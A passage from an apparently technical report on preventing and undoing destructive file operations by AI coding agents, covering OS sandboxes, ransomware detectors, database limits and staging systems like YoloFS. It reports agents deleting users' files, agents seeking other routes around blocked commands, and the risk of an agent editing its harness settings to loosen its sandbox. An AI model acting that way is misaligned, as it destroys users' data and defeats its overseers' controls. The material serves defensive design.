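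Command blocks work best against accidents in which the damage is visible in the command's text. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's analysis of a log from a Mac on which Claude Code had deleted most of the user's files. The agent had meant to delete three items from a project, but its command also named the user's entire home folder. A rule against deleting that folder would have prevented the loss, and it would almost never get in the way because hardly anyone wants an agent to do that.

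The quoting errors on Windows are harder to catch because the submitted command can contain the correct path, so a filter for dangerous paths finds none. But once developers know about such an error, they can write a rule against that combination of shells and forced deletion, even before they fix the cause.

If the harness only reports that it blocked a command, the agent may look for another way to get the same result. In auto mode, Claude Code eventually asks the user when the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, so that a person can find out what it is trying to do.

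Developers also have to keep unnecessary refusals rare, or users will turn the protection off. One Cursor user in the study by Zhong and colleagues disabled the protection against deletion so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

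## What can an operating system refuse?

An operating system, unlike a command filter, can refuse a deletion at the moment a program attempts it, when the target is known. The theory behind such checks predates the personal computer.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel of specialists, found that no commercially available system could do this safely. A user with permission to write and run programs could take control of the machine, because its designers had prepared for accidents, not deliberate attacks.

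Anderson recommended building future systems around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The monitor consults a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might try to use. Each entry lists the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, and the monitor refuses any others.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and every access must pass through it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they can't know whether it works correctly in all cases.

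Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell operating system of the time. Its memory checks stopped whenever the system's own code ran on a user's behalf, so some accesses escaped them. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was also too large to verify. Linux now has more than 30 million lines of source code, and nobody can completely test even the small part that a single computer uses. A hostile program may exploit a flaw in that code, but an agent that has merely got a path wrong almost certainly won't, so the third requirement matters much less for accidents than for attacks.

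An agent that runs under its user's account shares the user's row in the monitor's table, so it has the same permissions. The operating system can refuse the agent something the user is allowed to do only if the agent has its own row.

### One deletion, from program to disk

Suppose an agent on a Linux computer runs a short Python program to delete a thesis. The program can't change the disk on its own, because the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode without direct access to the hardware. Only the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, has full control, so the program has to send it a request, called a *system call*. The program stores a number that means "remove this file" and the memory address of the file's path, then executes an instruction that transfers control of the processor to the kernel.

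The kernel follows the path, including any links, to the folder that lists the thesis. It has its own record of which process made the request and which account that process runs under. It first checks whether the account may change the folder, and then any additional security modules run their own checks. If every check passes, the file system removes the thesis from the folder. If any check fails, the program receives an error and the thesis stays in the folder.

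On Linux, deleting a file requires write permission on its folder, because deletion changes the folder's list of files. If a user marks her thesis as read-only but leaves its folder writable, the text is protected from changes, but the file can still be deleted.

The kernel's decision doesn't depend on how the agent's command is worded, because a shell command, a Python script and a build tool all have to make the same kind of request. A command filter has to decide from the text *c* before anything runs, whereas the kernel decides as *c* runs on the machine's actual state *s*, after the shell has replaced each variable with a path and the kernel has followed the links. In the case of the 48,218 files, a rule that allowed the agent to change only the test folder would not have stopped its script from following the junctions, but Windows would have refused to delete the live files they led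 to, because those files were stored outside that folder.

The kernel checks each request separately and doesn't reverse earlier ones. If a script deletes 7,000 files it has permission to delete and the kernel then refuses to delete another, the first 7,000 stay deleted.

### What the Linux mechanisms can refuse

Ordinary file permissions specify which accounts may read, change or run a file. They stop users from deleting system files or each other's documents. They can restrict an agent only if it has an account of its own.

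With ordinary permissions, the owner of a file can change who has access to it. *Mandatory access control* adds rules that only an administrator can change. The two common versions on Linux are SELinux and AppArmor. SELinux labels programs and files, and its rules set which programs can access which files based on those labels. AppArmor lists the paths that a particular program can use. Either can keep a web server out of people's home folders, even if the server runs with an administrator's rights. But most Linux distributions write these rules mainly for background services and leave programs that a user starts in a shell unrestricted.

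Mandatory rules can also block other protections. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, AppArmor on Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevents the sandboxing program Bubblewrap from creating the private environment it needs. Anthropic's remedy is an AppArmor profile that exempts only Bubblewrap. OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests turning the restriction off for the whole computer, which is simpler but also removes a protection for every other program.

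Landlock is a newer Linux mechanism that lets a program restrict itself without an administrator's help. This suits a harness, which can start each command with fewer rights than the user has. Each rule names a folder and the operations allowed within it, with separate rights for reading, writing, shortening and deleting files (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*, kernel documentation). Every process that the restricted process starts inherits the rules, and neither can remove them later. Landlock can only take rights away, so a command still needs ordinary permission for everything it does.

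The protection varies with the version of Linux. For example, Landlock couldn't restrict the shortening of files until its third version. Salaün advises developers to enforce whatever the user's kernel supports. That is better than refusing to run on older systems, but two people with the same harness may have different protection. Landlock also can't yet restrict some operations, such as changing a file's owner or permissions, which the ordinary rules still govern.

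System-call filtering, which Linux calls seccomp, refuses whole types of request. The filter can check a system call's number, but it receives a file's path only as a memory address and can't read the text stored there. It can therefore block all deletions, but not just those in a particular folder. It works well for blocking something completely, such as network connections. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex used seccomp this way on Linux and relied on Landlock for files.

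A harness can also control which folders are available to a command. Bubblewrap and the container program Docker give a process its own set of folders, where some are writable, some are read-only and others are left out. A command can't delete a backup drive that has been left out. Containers share the kernel of the computer they run on, while a virtual machine has its own, so Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. Even a virtual machine doesn't protect a project folder that the user shares with it and leaves writable.

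### Apple and Windows

Apple's Seatbelt limits a process to the operations its profile permits. It predates coding agents by many years, and both Claude Code and Codex now use it on Macs. System Integrity Protection, which Apple introduced in 2015, stops even an administrator from changing important parts of macOS. It doesn't protect the user's own files, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting every photograph on a Mac.

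Microsoft designed Controlled Folder Access, a Windows feature, to protect against ransomware. Once a user turns it on, only trusted programs can change files in protected folders such as Documents and Pictures, which would stop an unfamiliar encryption program. But an agent often works through well-known programs, and a user who adds Python to the trusted list so that the agent can do its job also lets every script that Python runs change those files.

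Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited a coding agent, according to Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. When he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to choose between approving nearly every command and letting Codex run without restrictions. His team considered three existing features:

- AppContainer gives strong isolation to apps that know in advance what they need, but a coding agent may need almost any program.
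- Windows Sandbox provides a temporary desktop in a virtual machine, but the agent has to work on the user's actual files, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write to a project, the team would have had to mark the project as less trusted, which would have opened it to every other program at that level.

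OpenAI instead built a sandbox from older parts of Windows. The sandbox creates an identity that belongs to no person and gives it permission to write and delete in the project folder. It then starts each command so that Windows checks every change twice, once against the account's permissions and once against the permissions of a short list of identities that includes the new one. A change to the user's other documents normally passes the first check but fails the second, so Windows refuses it.

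The first version tried to block network access with settings that a program could ignore. The final version runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses the firewall to block network access for one of them. This setup requires an administrator's approval during installation. According to Wiesen, the hard part was keeping ordinary programming tools working under these restrictions.

### Permission to write is permission to ruin

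None of these mechanisms restricts what a program writes to a file it is allowed to modify. Correcting a spelling mistake in a thesis and encrypting the thesis both involve opening the file, reading it and writing new bytes. As Salaün explains, the kernel checks permission when a program opens a file, but not for each later read or write.

Let *G*(*p*, *o*, *f*) be the system's decision when process *p* requests operation *o* on file *f*. Correcting a thesis and encrypting it can have the same *p*, the same *o* (writing) and the same *f*, so the system must either allow both or block both, and blocking both makes the thesis impossible to edit. Unlike a filter, the kernel has the exact target, but it can't determine from the request whether the owner would want the new contents.

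Letting a process write files but not delete them does little to protect data, because the process can still overwrite every byte of a file. Denying deletion also breaks programs that save a document by renaming a new copy over the old one, since Landlock requires the right to remove files for renaming too.

The system could in principle examine the new contents before it accepts them. But people have good reasons to encrypt files, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks like any other number. The contents would have to be compared with what the user intended, which is not recorded anywhere in the file system. (The next section considers programs that look for suspicious patterns of change.)

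Access control can still limit how much an agent can damage. If William Baude's agent had been allowed to write only to the notes that needed new page numbers, it could not have deleted his syllabus. It could still have ruined the notes, because correcting them requires the same write permission as ruining them.

### Files that can only grow or never change

Linux and some other systems offer two file attributes that are partial exceptions to this argument. A program can add data to the end of an *append-only* file but can't change or remove what is already there. Nobody can change, rename or delete an *immutable* file until someone removes the attribute.

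The append-only attribute suits records that only grow, such as a log of an agent's commands. An agent could fill such a log with nonsense, but earlier entries would survive. The immutable attribute suits finished work, such as last year's accounts or the raw footage of a television series. Neither attribute is much use for a document that someone is still editing, since almost any correction changes existing text.

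The protection depends on who can remove the attribute. On Linux this normally takes administrator rights, so an agent running under an ordinary account can't do it, but one running as an administrator can. macOS also has a lock that the file's owner can remove. It prevents accidental changes by most programs, but an agent running under the owner's account can unlock the file. Both attributes work only within the file system, so they don't stop a program that writes directly to the disk.

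### An agent with three kinds of access

Suppose an agent is allowed to read and write its project folder but only read the rest of the user's home folder. It has no administrator rights. It cannot reach the backups, which are on another machine, and it cannot read any stored password or key for them. The table shows what the agent could destroy.

| Operation | Project | Rest of the home folder | Backups |
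|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Every file | Nothing | Nothing |
| Encryption | Every file, unless someone has the key | Nothing, though the agent could make encrypted copies in the project | Nothing |
| Disk erasure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Disk erasure after someone grants access to the raw disk | Everything | Everything on the same disk | Nothing |

The system refuses disk erasure in the third row because an ordinary account can't write to the raw disk. In the last row, somebody has removed that protection, for example by giving a container full access to the computer's devices. Erasure works below the file system, so folder permissions don't prevent it, and the agent could destroy a file that it had no permission to read.

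If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent encrypts the project at four in the afternoon, the user loses up to 16 hours of work on that project and nothing else. But if the backup program keeps only one version, the next midnight's backup can replace the good copy with the encrypted one, even though the agent has no access to the backups.

Permission to read files can also let an agent destroy data. Anthropic points out that, by default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that commonly hold cloud keys. An agent with such a key and a network connection could delete data in the cloud, where the local computer's rules don't apply. Users can block commands from reading those files. Claude Code also asks for approval the first time a sandboxed command needs a new internet domain. Codex turns off network access for commands by default, according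 to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

### Which coding agents use a sandbox

Zhong and colleagues compared the default sandboxes of six harnesses. The rows below for Codex and Claude Code follow their developers' documentation from June to November 2026, and the other four rows come from that comparison.

| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | If a command doesn't work inside it |
|---|---|---|
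| Codex | On by default | Codex asks for approval to go outside |
| Cursor | On by default | Cursor offers to rerun the command outside |
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Claude Code may ask to rerun the command outside |
| VS Code Copilot | Off until the user turns it on | Not reported |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Not reported |
| OpenCode | None | – |

These settings change quickly. The comparison lists Landlock as Codex's sandbox on Linux, but by June 2026 OpenAI had moved to Bubblewrap with system-call filtering. The rows for the other harnesses may be out of date too. The comparison also lists Landlock for Cursor, but Landlock runs only on Linux, so that entry doesn't show what protection the Windows users had when Cursor emptied their drives.

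Even when switched on, different sandboxes can protect different things. Codex can normally write anywhere in the project except a few protected places, including the folder where Git keeps its history. Committed versions therefore survive even if the agent deletes every other file in the project, but the agent can't record a new version without going outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox allows writing in the working folder and all its subfolders, which normally include Git's history. OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in folders without version control, where the user would have no earlier version to return to.

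One of Anderson's requirements is that every access pass through the check, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file-editing tools, any connected tool servers and the scripts that the harness runs automatically work outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends putting the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or a larger sandbox that Anthropic offers as a preview.

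The requirement also fails if the sandbox doesn't start. When a component is missing or the system doesn't support the sandbox, as with native Windows, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An organisation can change the settings so that Claude Code refuses to start instead, and can also forbid it from rerunning failed commands outside the sandbox. Both changes make the protection more dependable, but they also make Claude Code more likely to stop working on some computers.

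The sandbox should also be safe from tampering. A harness reads its settings from files, and an agent that could edit those files might loosen its restrictions for the next session. This is one reason Codex makes its settings folder in the project read-only. Anthropic advises users of its larger sandbox to block writing to any other place from which Claude Code loads settings. On Linux, that sandbox lists protected files when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a project that the agent creates later in the session. On a Mac, the sandbox avoids this gap by checking each write as it happens.

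### When the sandbox doesn't fit the work

Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox was poorly suited to the task in 41 of the 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, building a program or using a graphics processor. Others were too loose to prevent the harm, for instance when an agent deleted project files it had permission to write. The count of 41 includes both faults and, like the other counts from these reports, can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail.

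Many programming tools keep settings, downloaded packages and temporary files outside the project. A sandbox that excludes those folders breaks the tools, but the agent can damage any folder a developer adds to fix this. The rules also have to be set before the work starts. A command under Landlock can't regain a right it has given up, and Docker and Bubblewrap set their folder layout at launch. If a task turns out to need another folder, somebody has to change the rules and run the command again.

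When a sandbox makes a command fail, harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox. This approval prompt is no more informative than any other, and if the user agrees, the command runs with the user's full rights. In the June 2026 case in which Cursor emptied a C: drive, the user had asked the agent to move a folder from his desktop to another drive. A sandbox limited to one project would have blocked that move. He would probably have let the agent work outside the sandbox, since he wanted the folder moved, and the faulty deletion could then have run as it did.

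Repeated prompts also lead users to turn the sandbox off altogether, according to Zhong and colleagues. Giving the sandbox access to one more folder is safer than running a command outside it. Anthropic recommends this when a tool needs to write to a particular folder, and Codex has a similar setting. The user still has to find out which folder the tool needs, and error messages don't always identify it.

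Even with these faults, a sandbox probably reduces how many decisions a user has to make. If an agent runs 300 commands in a session and the sandbox blocks six, the user answers six prompts instead of as many as 300. She may read six with some care, although she may also come to expect blocked commands to be harmless, because most are.

The conflict is much smaller if the agent works where it can't destroy anything valuable. DeepSeek trains its agents in isolated environments, and one unit of its system creates about three million of them a day. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the possibility that agents will corrupt file systems as one reason for controlling their access. If an agent ruins such an environment, DeepSeek loses one attempt at a training task. A user could similarly let an agent work freely on a copy of her project in a virtual machine.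 But she wants the finished work back, and if she copies everything back without checking it, she will copy any damage too.

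## Can encryption or mass deletion be recognised while it is under way?

A program that reads one document after another and replaces each with random-looking bytes is probably encrypting them. An operating system can detect this pattern only over a series of write requests, because a single request doesn't show whether the program is correcting a document or ruining it. A detector that identifies the pattern after ten files can still save the rest.

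### What detectors look for

A ransomware detector usually runs close to the file system, where it can track which files each program opens, reads, writes, renames and deletes. It combines several signals because each also has innocent causes.

One signal of encryption is a change of file type. Most formats have characteristic bytes in fixed places that identify a file as, for example, a PDF or a photograph. Encryption scrambles these bytes, so the file no longer matches any known type. One change of type means little, because a new version of a word processor may also convert old documents to another format, but a hundred within a minute are suspicious.

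The detector also counts operations. A program that encrypts or deletes everything it can reach has to list many folders and then write, rename or delete many files, usually in a short time.

A *decoy file* is an unused file placed where a program working through the folders will come across it. No one has a reason to change it, so any change is suspicious. If there are *d* decoys among *n* real files, a program that damages files in random order will damage an average of *n*/(*d* + 1) real files before it reaches a decoy. With 10,000 real files and 99 decoys, the average is 100.

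### Entropy, and why compressed files look encrypted

The remaining signal is a rise in the randomness of the contents, which detectors measure as *Shannon entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A byte can have 256 values. In the formula, *p* is the share of the file's bytes that have a given value, and the sum covers every value that occurs in the file. A file that repeats a single byte has an entropy of 0. If all 256 values are equally common, each *p* is 1/256 and H reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte. Ordinary English text has an entropy between 4 and 5.

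Encryption removes every visible pattern, so the byte values in an encrypted file are almost equally common and its entropy (H) is close to 8 bits per byte. For example, *ShieldFS* (Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues, 2016) includes a log of an attack in which the attacking program read a Word document with an entropy of about 5.5 bits per byte and wrote back data with an entropy of almost 8.

Compression has nearly the same effect. Suppose a text of one million bytes contains only 4 bits of information per byte. A good compression program can store this information in 500,000 bytes, each of which then carries 8 bits. A well-compressed file therefore also has an entropy close to 8, which is why *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) warns that relying on entropy alone leads to false alarms. More elaborate tests of randomness do better, and one method it cites recognised encrypted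 contents with up to 97% accuracy.

The overlap affects ordinary documents too. Modern office formats, PDFs and photographs are already compressed, so encrypting them raises their entropy only slightly.

### CryptoDrop and ShieldFS

Two detectors from 2016 established this approach. Scaife, Carter and colleagues presented one of them, CryptoDrop, in *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*. It watches the user's documents instead of looking for known malicious programs. Its three main signals are a change of file type, a rise in entropy, and a lack of similarity between the old and new versions of a file. Each suspicious operation adds points to the score of the process responsible. At 200 points, or sooner if all three signals appear, CryptoDrop suspends the process and asks the user whether to let it continue.

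The researchers tested CryptoDrop on 492 working ransomware samples from 14 families, in a virtual machine with 5,099 documents. It detected every sample, after a median loss of 10 files and a maximum of 33. Among 30 ordinary Windows programs, only the compression program 7-zip set off an alarm. Microsoft Excel came fairly close, reaching 150 points while a tester filled in a spreadsheet and drew two charts.

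The number of files lost before a program is stopped depends partly on which files it attacks first. The CTB-Locker ransomware family started with the smallest files, and CryptoDrop's similarity test doesn't work on files under 512 bytes. CTB-Locker samples typically encrypted 29 files before CryptoDrop stopped them. When the researchers removed these small files and reran one sample, it encrypted only seven.

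The three signals are not independent. A program that replaces text files with compressed copies, for example, changes the type, the entropy and the similarity all at once. Scaife and colleagues assume independence when they argue that an innocent program is very unlikely to show all three signals, because they multiply the three separate probabilities. If each were 5%, the product would be 0.0125%.

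ShieldFS is a detector trained to distinguish ransomware from normal activity. Continella and colleagues recorded about 1.7 billion file operations on 11 volunteers' computers and compared them with recordings of 383 ransomware samples. The detector uses the entropy of written data and five counts, such as the share of all files that a process has read or renamed. It also searches the memory of suspicious processes for traces of an encryption key.

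In a later test, ShieldFS detected 298 of 305 new samples (97.7%) without a false alarm. The samples included seven families that were not in the training data. The seven samples it missed had each encrypted fewer than 30 files by the end of the test.

ShieldFS copies a file before an unfamiliar process changes it, and it restored all 97,256 damaged files from these copies. That is about 319 files per sample, so detection alone would have left far more damage than CryptoDrop's median of ten. (The next section covers this kind of undo.)

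### Results from 2025 and 2026

Papers on newer detectors often report excellent results, but these depend on the test conditions. *ranDecepter* (2025) describes a test with 1,134 samples from 30 families. The detector recognised 204 of them before any damage because they created files with name endings known from earlier ransomware. It stopped most of the others without losing a file, partly because they wrote ransom notes. The 16 samples that it recognised only by high entropy destroyed an average of seven files each. An agent that damages files by mistake writes no ransom note and uses no known ransomware file ending, so results that depend on these signs don't apply to it.

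*DEFEAT* (Ahmed, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of detectors that examine each file separately. About 44% of the 67 ransomware families in its data use more than one file to encrypt a document, for example by writing the encrypted version to a new file and then deleting the original, so each file's history looks harmless on its own. DEFEAT joins the related operations into one sequence and compares its structure with known patterns. Its reported accuracy is 99.2%, compared with about 92% for three older detectors.

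That comparison is hard to assess because the test set supposedly combines 118,889 sequences from new ransomware samples with most of the main dataset, but contains only 118,890 sequences in total.

The false-alarm figures are more informative. DEFEAT misclassified 0.53% of all harmless sequences, or 272 of them. But most harmless sequences looked nothing like encryption. Only 956 passed a preliminary filter that looks for a write combined with a read, a deletion or a renaming, and DEFEAT misclassified 28.4% of those. Coding agents read and rewrite files all the time, so the 28.4% figure is probably the better guide to how DEFEAT would treat them.

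DEFEAT doesn't yet stop an attack. A single encrypted file gives it enough information to make a decision, but it only records file operations live and analyses the stored logs later.

Unfamiliar ransomware is still difficult for some systems to detect. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports a test with 16 families that were new to the detector. It recognised an average of only about 44% of the samples per family, and 55% of all samples. DEFEAT's results come from different data and methods, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they show that a high score in one laboratory doesn't guarantee similar protection elsewhere.

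Other researchers have put the detector outside the computer it protects. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a system that reconstructs file activity from disk requests and measures how the entropy of the written blocks changes. A program with administrator rights on the computer can't simply switch such a monitor off. But a disk request doesn't normally identify the process behind it, so the monitor may have to block the whole computer to stop one program.

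An attacker who knows how a detector works can adapt to it, as both 2016 papers acknowledge. Good results against existing ransomware may therefore not last.

### When the process belongs to a trusted agent

CryptoDrop monitors what happens to the data, so it can detect ransomware whose code has not been seen before. In its test, it stopped a PowerShell script after 10 or 11 files, while only 8 of 57 antivirus products recognised the script. This matters for agents because antivirus products would be just as unlikely to recognise a script an agent has just written.

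However, the user started the agent's process and wants it to keep running. A security product that exempts trusted programs may ignore it. A product that monitors the agent will detect a lot of activity that would be alarming in any other program. An agent may reformat every file in a project, rename thousands of photographs, or delete a folder of downloaded packages and reinstall them. Even without an agent, ShieldFS raised a false alarm when the programming tool Visual Studio wrote 175 files with high entropy.

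Scaife and colleagues acknowledge that CryptoDrop can't tell whether a user or ransomware is encrypting her documents. When an agent does the encrypting, knowing who started the process doesn't help, because the user started it whether or not she wanted the files encrypted.

An agent's mistakes also produce fewer signals than ransomware does.

| Signal | Encryption of many files | Deletion of many files | Faulty rewriting of one file |
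|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in entropy | Usually, but small for compressed files | None | Rarely |
| Change of file type | Usually | None | Rarely |
| Little similarity to the old version | Yes | None | Only if most of the contents are gone |
| Many operations | Yes | Yes | None |
| Changed decoy | If the program reaches one | If the program reaches one | None |

Deletion leaves no new contents to measure, so a detector can rely only on the number of deletions and on whether decoy files are among them. An agent told to tidy up might delete a decoy because no one ever opens it, which would trigger a false alarm if the agent had otherwise done the job well.

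A bulk renaming can be even harder to judge. In the forum thread *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, many files seem to have been given the same new name and overwritten one another. The contents of the surviving files didn't change, and a correct renaming would have involved just as many operations. A reply recommends listing the new names first and checking that no two are the same. This check suits the mistake much better than measuring randomness would.

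The detector also needs to add up suspicious activity across processes. A harness often starts a new process for each command, so a score that restarts at zero with each process may never reach the alarm level. CryptoDrop can suspend a whole family of processes, and ShieldFS has a second model that treats all activity on the computer as coming from one program. For an agent, the natural unit to score is the harness and every process it starts.

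### Ten files or five seconds

In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent's script deleted about 468 live files a second. If a detector had stopped it after ten files, it would have run for about 0.02 seconds. If a person had noticed immediately and taken five seconds to stop it, the script would have deleted about 2,340 files. That would still have saved 95% of the files, so a prominent stop button is useful if someone is watching.

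It is optimistic to assume that a detector could recognise a mass deletion after ten files. That figure comes from CryptoDrop's results with ransomware, where most of the evidence came from the files' new contents, and deletion writes no new contents. A detector that raised an alarm after every tenth deletion would constantly interrupt an agent. The script would have reached a threshold of 1,000 deletions in just over two seconds.

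Users often can't react in time. In *Deleting all files from a disk using an agent*, a Cursor user reports that an agent cleared a whole disk within seconds and that he lost a terabyte of work files. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a slower case from July 2026, in which a deletion started by Claude Code ran for about four minutes on a computer belonging to the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. According to the blog, the agent noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the process, but a safety classifier blocked it twice, and the user had to shut down the Linux environment himself. The blog includes no reply from Anthropic and gets some technical details wrong, so it is weak evidence for the exact sequence. Still, detecting a deletion does little good if the harness blocks the command to stop it because it classes that command as risky.

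A *rate limit* slows a process down whether or not anyone suspects it. At ten deletions a second, deleting all 48,218 files would have taken 80 minutes, and a person who reacted within five seconds would have lost no more than 50. The limit also slows legitimate work. Deleting the 7,332 test files the developer wanted to remove would have taken 12 minutes instead of about 14 seconds.

A limit on the total number of deletions might suit such a task better. If the harness had counted 7,332 ordinary files in the test folder beforehand and stopped the script after that many deletions, the developer would have kept most of his live files, though some might have been among those deleted.

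Neither limit takes account of value. An agent that overwrites the only copy of a thesis performs one operation, well below any practical threshold.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. Let *r* be the share of tasks that really are destructive, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless tasks that set off an alarm. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

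*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Suppose a company's agents carry out one million tasks a year, ten of which destroy data, and a detector catches 99% of those ten. The table shows the results for three false-alarm rates. The lowest is one that Continella and colleagues measured for ShieldFS, and the other two are the rates for DEFEAT. ShieldFS's rate is per process and DEFEAT's are per sequence of file operations, so applying them to tasks is only an illustration.

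| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.038% | About 10 | About 380 | 1 in 39 |
| 0.53% | About 10 | About 5,300 | 1 in 536 |
| 28.4% | About 10 | About 284,000 | 1 in 29,000 |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be real. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 1999, and Scaife and colleagues cite his work. The result depends strongly on *r*, so an alarm is much more likely to be real on a computer that ransomware has already infected.

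Continella and colleagues found two cases of false alarms in 643 hours of ShieldFS recordings from real use. If each case was a single alarm, a computer used for eight hours a day would have roughly one every 40 working days, which most people could put up with. A company with 1,000 such computers would have about 25 a day. The researchers later removed the cause of one case, which might halve that number.

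How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the detector responds. If it prompts the user for approval, she may get used to approving everything, as people do with other prompts. If it ends the process, it may leave a task half finished. Pausing the process or making an extra copy of the files does much less harm, so a detector that responds this way can be more sensitive.

### Encryption inside a database

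A database usually keeps its tables in a few large files. When an application changes a customer's address, it sends a request to the database server, which later writes the changed block to one of these files. If an agent sends a request to encrypt every address, the server writes to the same files in the same way. A file monitor therefore records a trusted program updating its own data as usual, with no files deleted, renamed or changed in type.

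Entropy may not reveal encryption in a database either, because many organisations have their database server compress or encrypt everything it stores, so every block it writes already has an entropy close to 8 bits per byte. Ahmed and colleagues include database servers among the programs whose normal activity can resemble encryption. Even on a server that does not compress or encrypt its data, the encryption of a small but important table can go unnoticed. JADEPUFFER's agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, which would total less than three megabytes if each were two kilobytes. CryptoDrop would not have examined these writes, because it watches only the folders that hold users' documents.

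The database server can record which account made a request, which table it involved, how many rows changed, and whether the request called an encryption function. An account that normally changes one setting a week and suddenly rewrites all 1,342 settings is easy to spot in this record, even though the same activity is almost invisible in the file system.

The server can also limit bulk changes. Databases can group changes into a *transaction*, which becomes permanent only when the server commits it. Before then, a rule could count the changed rows and cancel the transaction if there are more than, say, 100. MySQL also has an optional mode that blocks updates and deletions unless the request narrows down the rows or sets a maximum number. But any session can switch this mode off, and it doesn't cover removing a whole table, which MySQL makes permanent immediately.

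Limits like these cause fewer false alarms if administrators set them separately for each table. A shop may change the prices of all its products every night but may never need to replace every configuration item at once. When a new version of an application has to convert a whole table, an administrator can lift the limit for that job, but the agent's account should not be able to.

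## Can an agent's changes be held back and undone?

A database server can cancel a whole transaction before it commits, but an ordinary file system applies a program's deletions at once. Three techniques give files some of the same protection. Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until someone accepts them. Snapshots preserve earlier states of the files, and transactions make a group of changes take effect either completely or not at all.

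These techniques move the decision from before a command runs to after it. A command filter, or a user reading an approval prompt, has to predict the effect E(*c*, *s*) from the command *c*. With staging, the command runs first, and the agent or the user then compares the files that changed with the changes the task required. A deletion hidden inside nested scripts appears in that comparison like any other. But the agent or the user still has to recognise it as damage, and staging works only for effects that the computer can hold back.

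### What Git, snapshots and layers leave out

Git already gives programmers a form of undo, but it covers only the project's own files, and it skips any that users tell it to ignore, often because they are very large or contain passwords. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, as happened in the case of the 48,218 files. Extending Git to every file an agent can reach would be slow, because Git finds changes by scanning folders and stores separate copies of what has changed. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, agents also routinely destroy uncommitted work with Git's own commands.

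Some harnesses save the project automatically. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that Gemini CLI copies the project's state to a separate Git repository before a tool such as the file editor changes anything. Cline makes such a copy after every tool use, including shell commands. These copies contain only project files, and agents often do damage elsewhere, so Cline's developers are too optimistic when they claim that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". Claude Code's rewind function has a larger gap because, as Anthropic warns, it doesn't track files changed by shell commands. It therefore couldn't reverse a deletion like the ones that emptied Cursor users' drives.

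Versioning file systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can save snapshots of a whole folder tree or disk, but restoring one undoes everybody's changes, not only the agent's. If an agent ruins a folder while its user writes a letter on the same disk, restoring the earlier snapshot can remove the letter too. In ZFS, a rollback also discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. Using these features also requires moving existing data to a disk in the right format.

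A layered file system, such as Linux's OverlayFS, puts a writable layer over a read-only base and presents the two as one set of folders. This is a form of staging, since the base stays intact. But renaming a file normally copies the whole file into the writable layer, which is slow for a large video. The layer also records only the combined result of all changes, so a user can't undo one command and keep the others. Adding a new layer for each command would solve this, but each added layer slows the search for files. When Zhong and colleagues tried it, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots.

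### How YoloFS works

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system, in response to their study of 290 reports. It sits between the agent's commands and the real file system, which the researchers call the base. The commands can access the whole disk, but only through YoloFS, so it can intercept every change they make.

YoloFS puts new and changed contents in a separate file store. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS first copies the file to the store, and the command changes the copy. A table in memory, the *override tree*, maps each changed path to a file in the store, a file in the base (perhaps under a different name), or nothing. YoloFS uses the base for all other paths. It also adds each change to a *journal*, together with what the path mapped to before.

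Suppose an agent is working in a folder with two files, notes.txt and chapter.txt. Its first command deletes notes.txt. YoloFS marks that path as leading to nothing and records the deletion in the journal, but the file remains on the real disk. The next command renames chapter.txt to final.txt. YoloFS points the new name to the old file in the base and marks the old name as leading to nothing. It doesn't copy the file's contents, so the file's size makes no difference.

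The agent then determines that the user wanted to keep the name chapter.txt and returns to the state before the renaming. Finally, the user accepts the result.

| Stage | On the real disk | What the agent finds | New journal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | notes.txt, chapter.txt | notes.txt, chapter.txt | None |
| Deletion | notes.txt, chapter.txt | chapter.txt | notes.txt deleted |
| Renaming | notes.txt, chapter.txt | final.txt | chapter.txt renamed to final.txt |
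| Return | notes.txt, chapter.txt | chapter.txt | Return to the state before the renaming |
| User commits | chapter.txt | chapter.txt | – |

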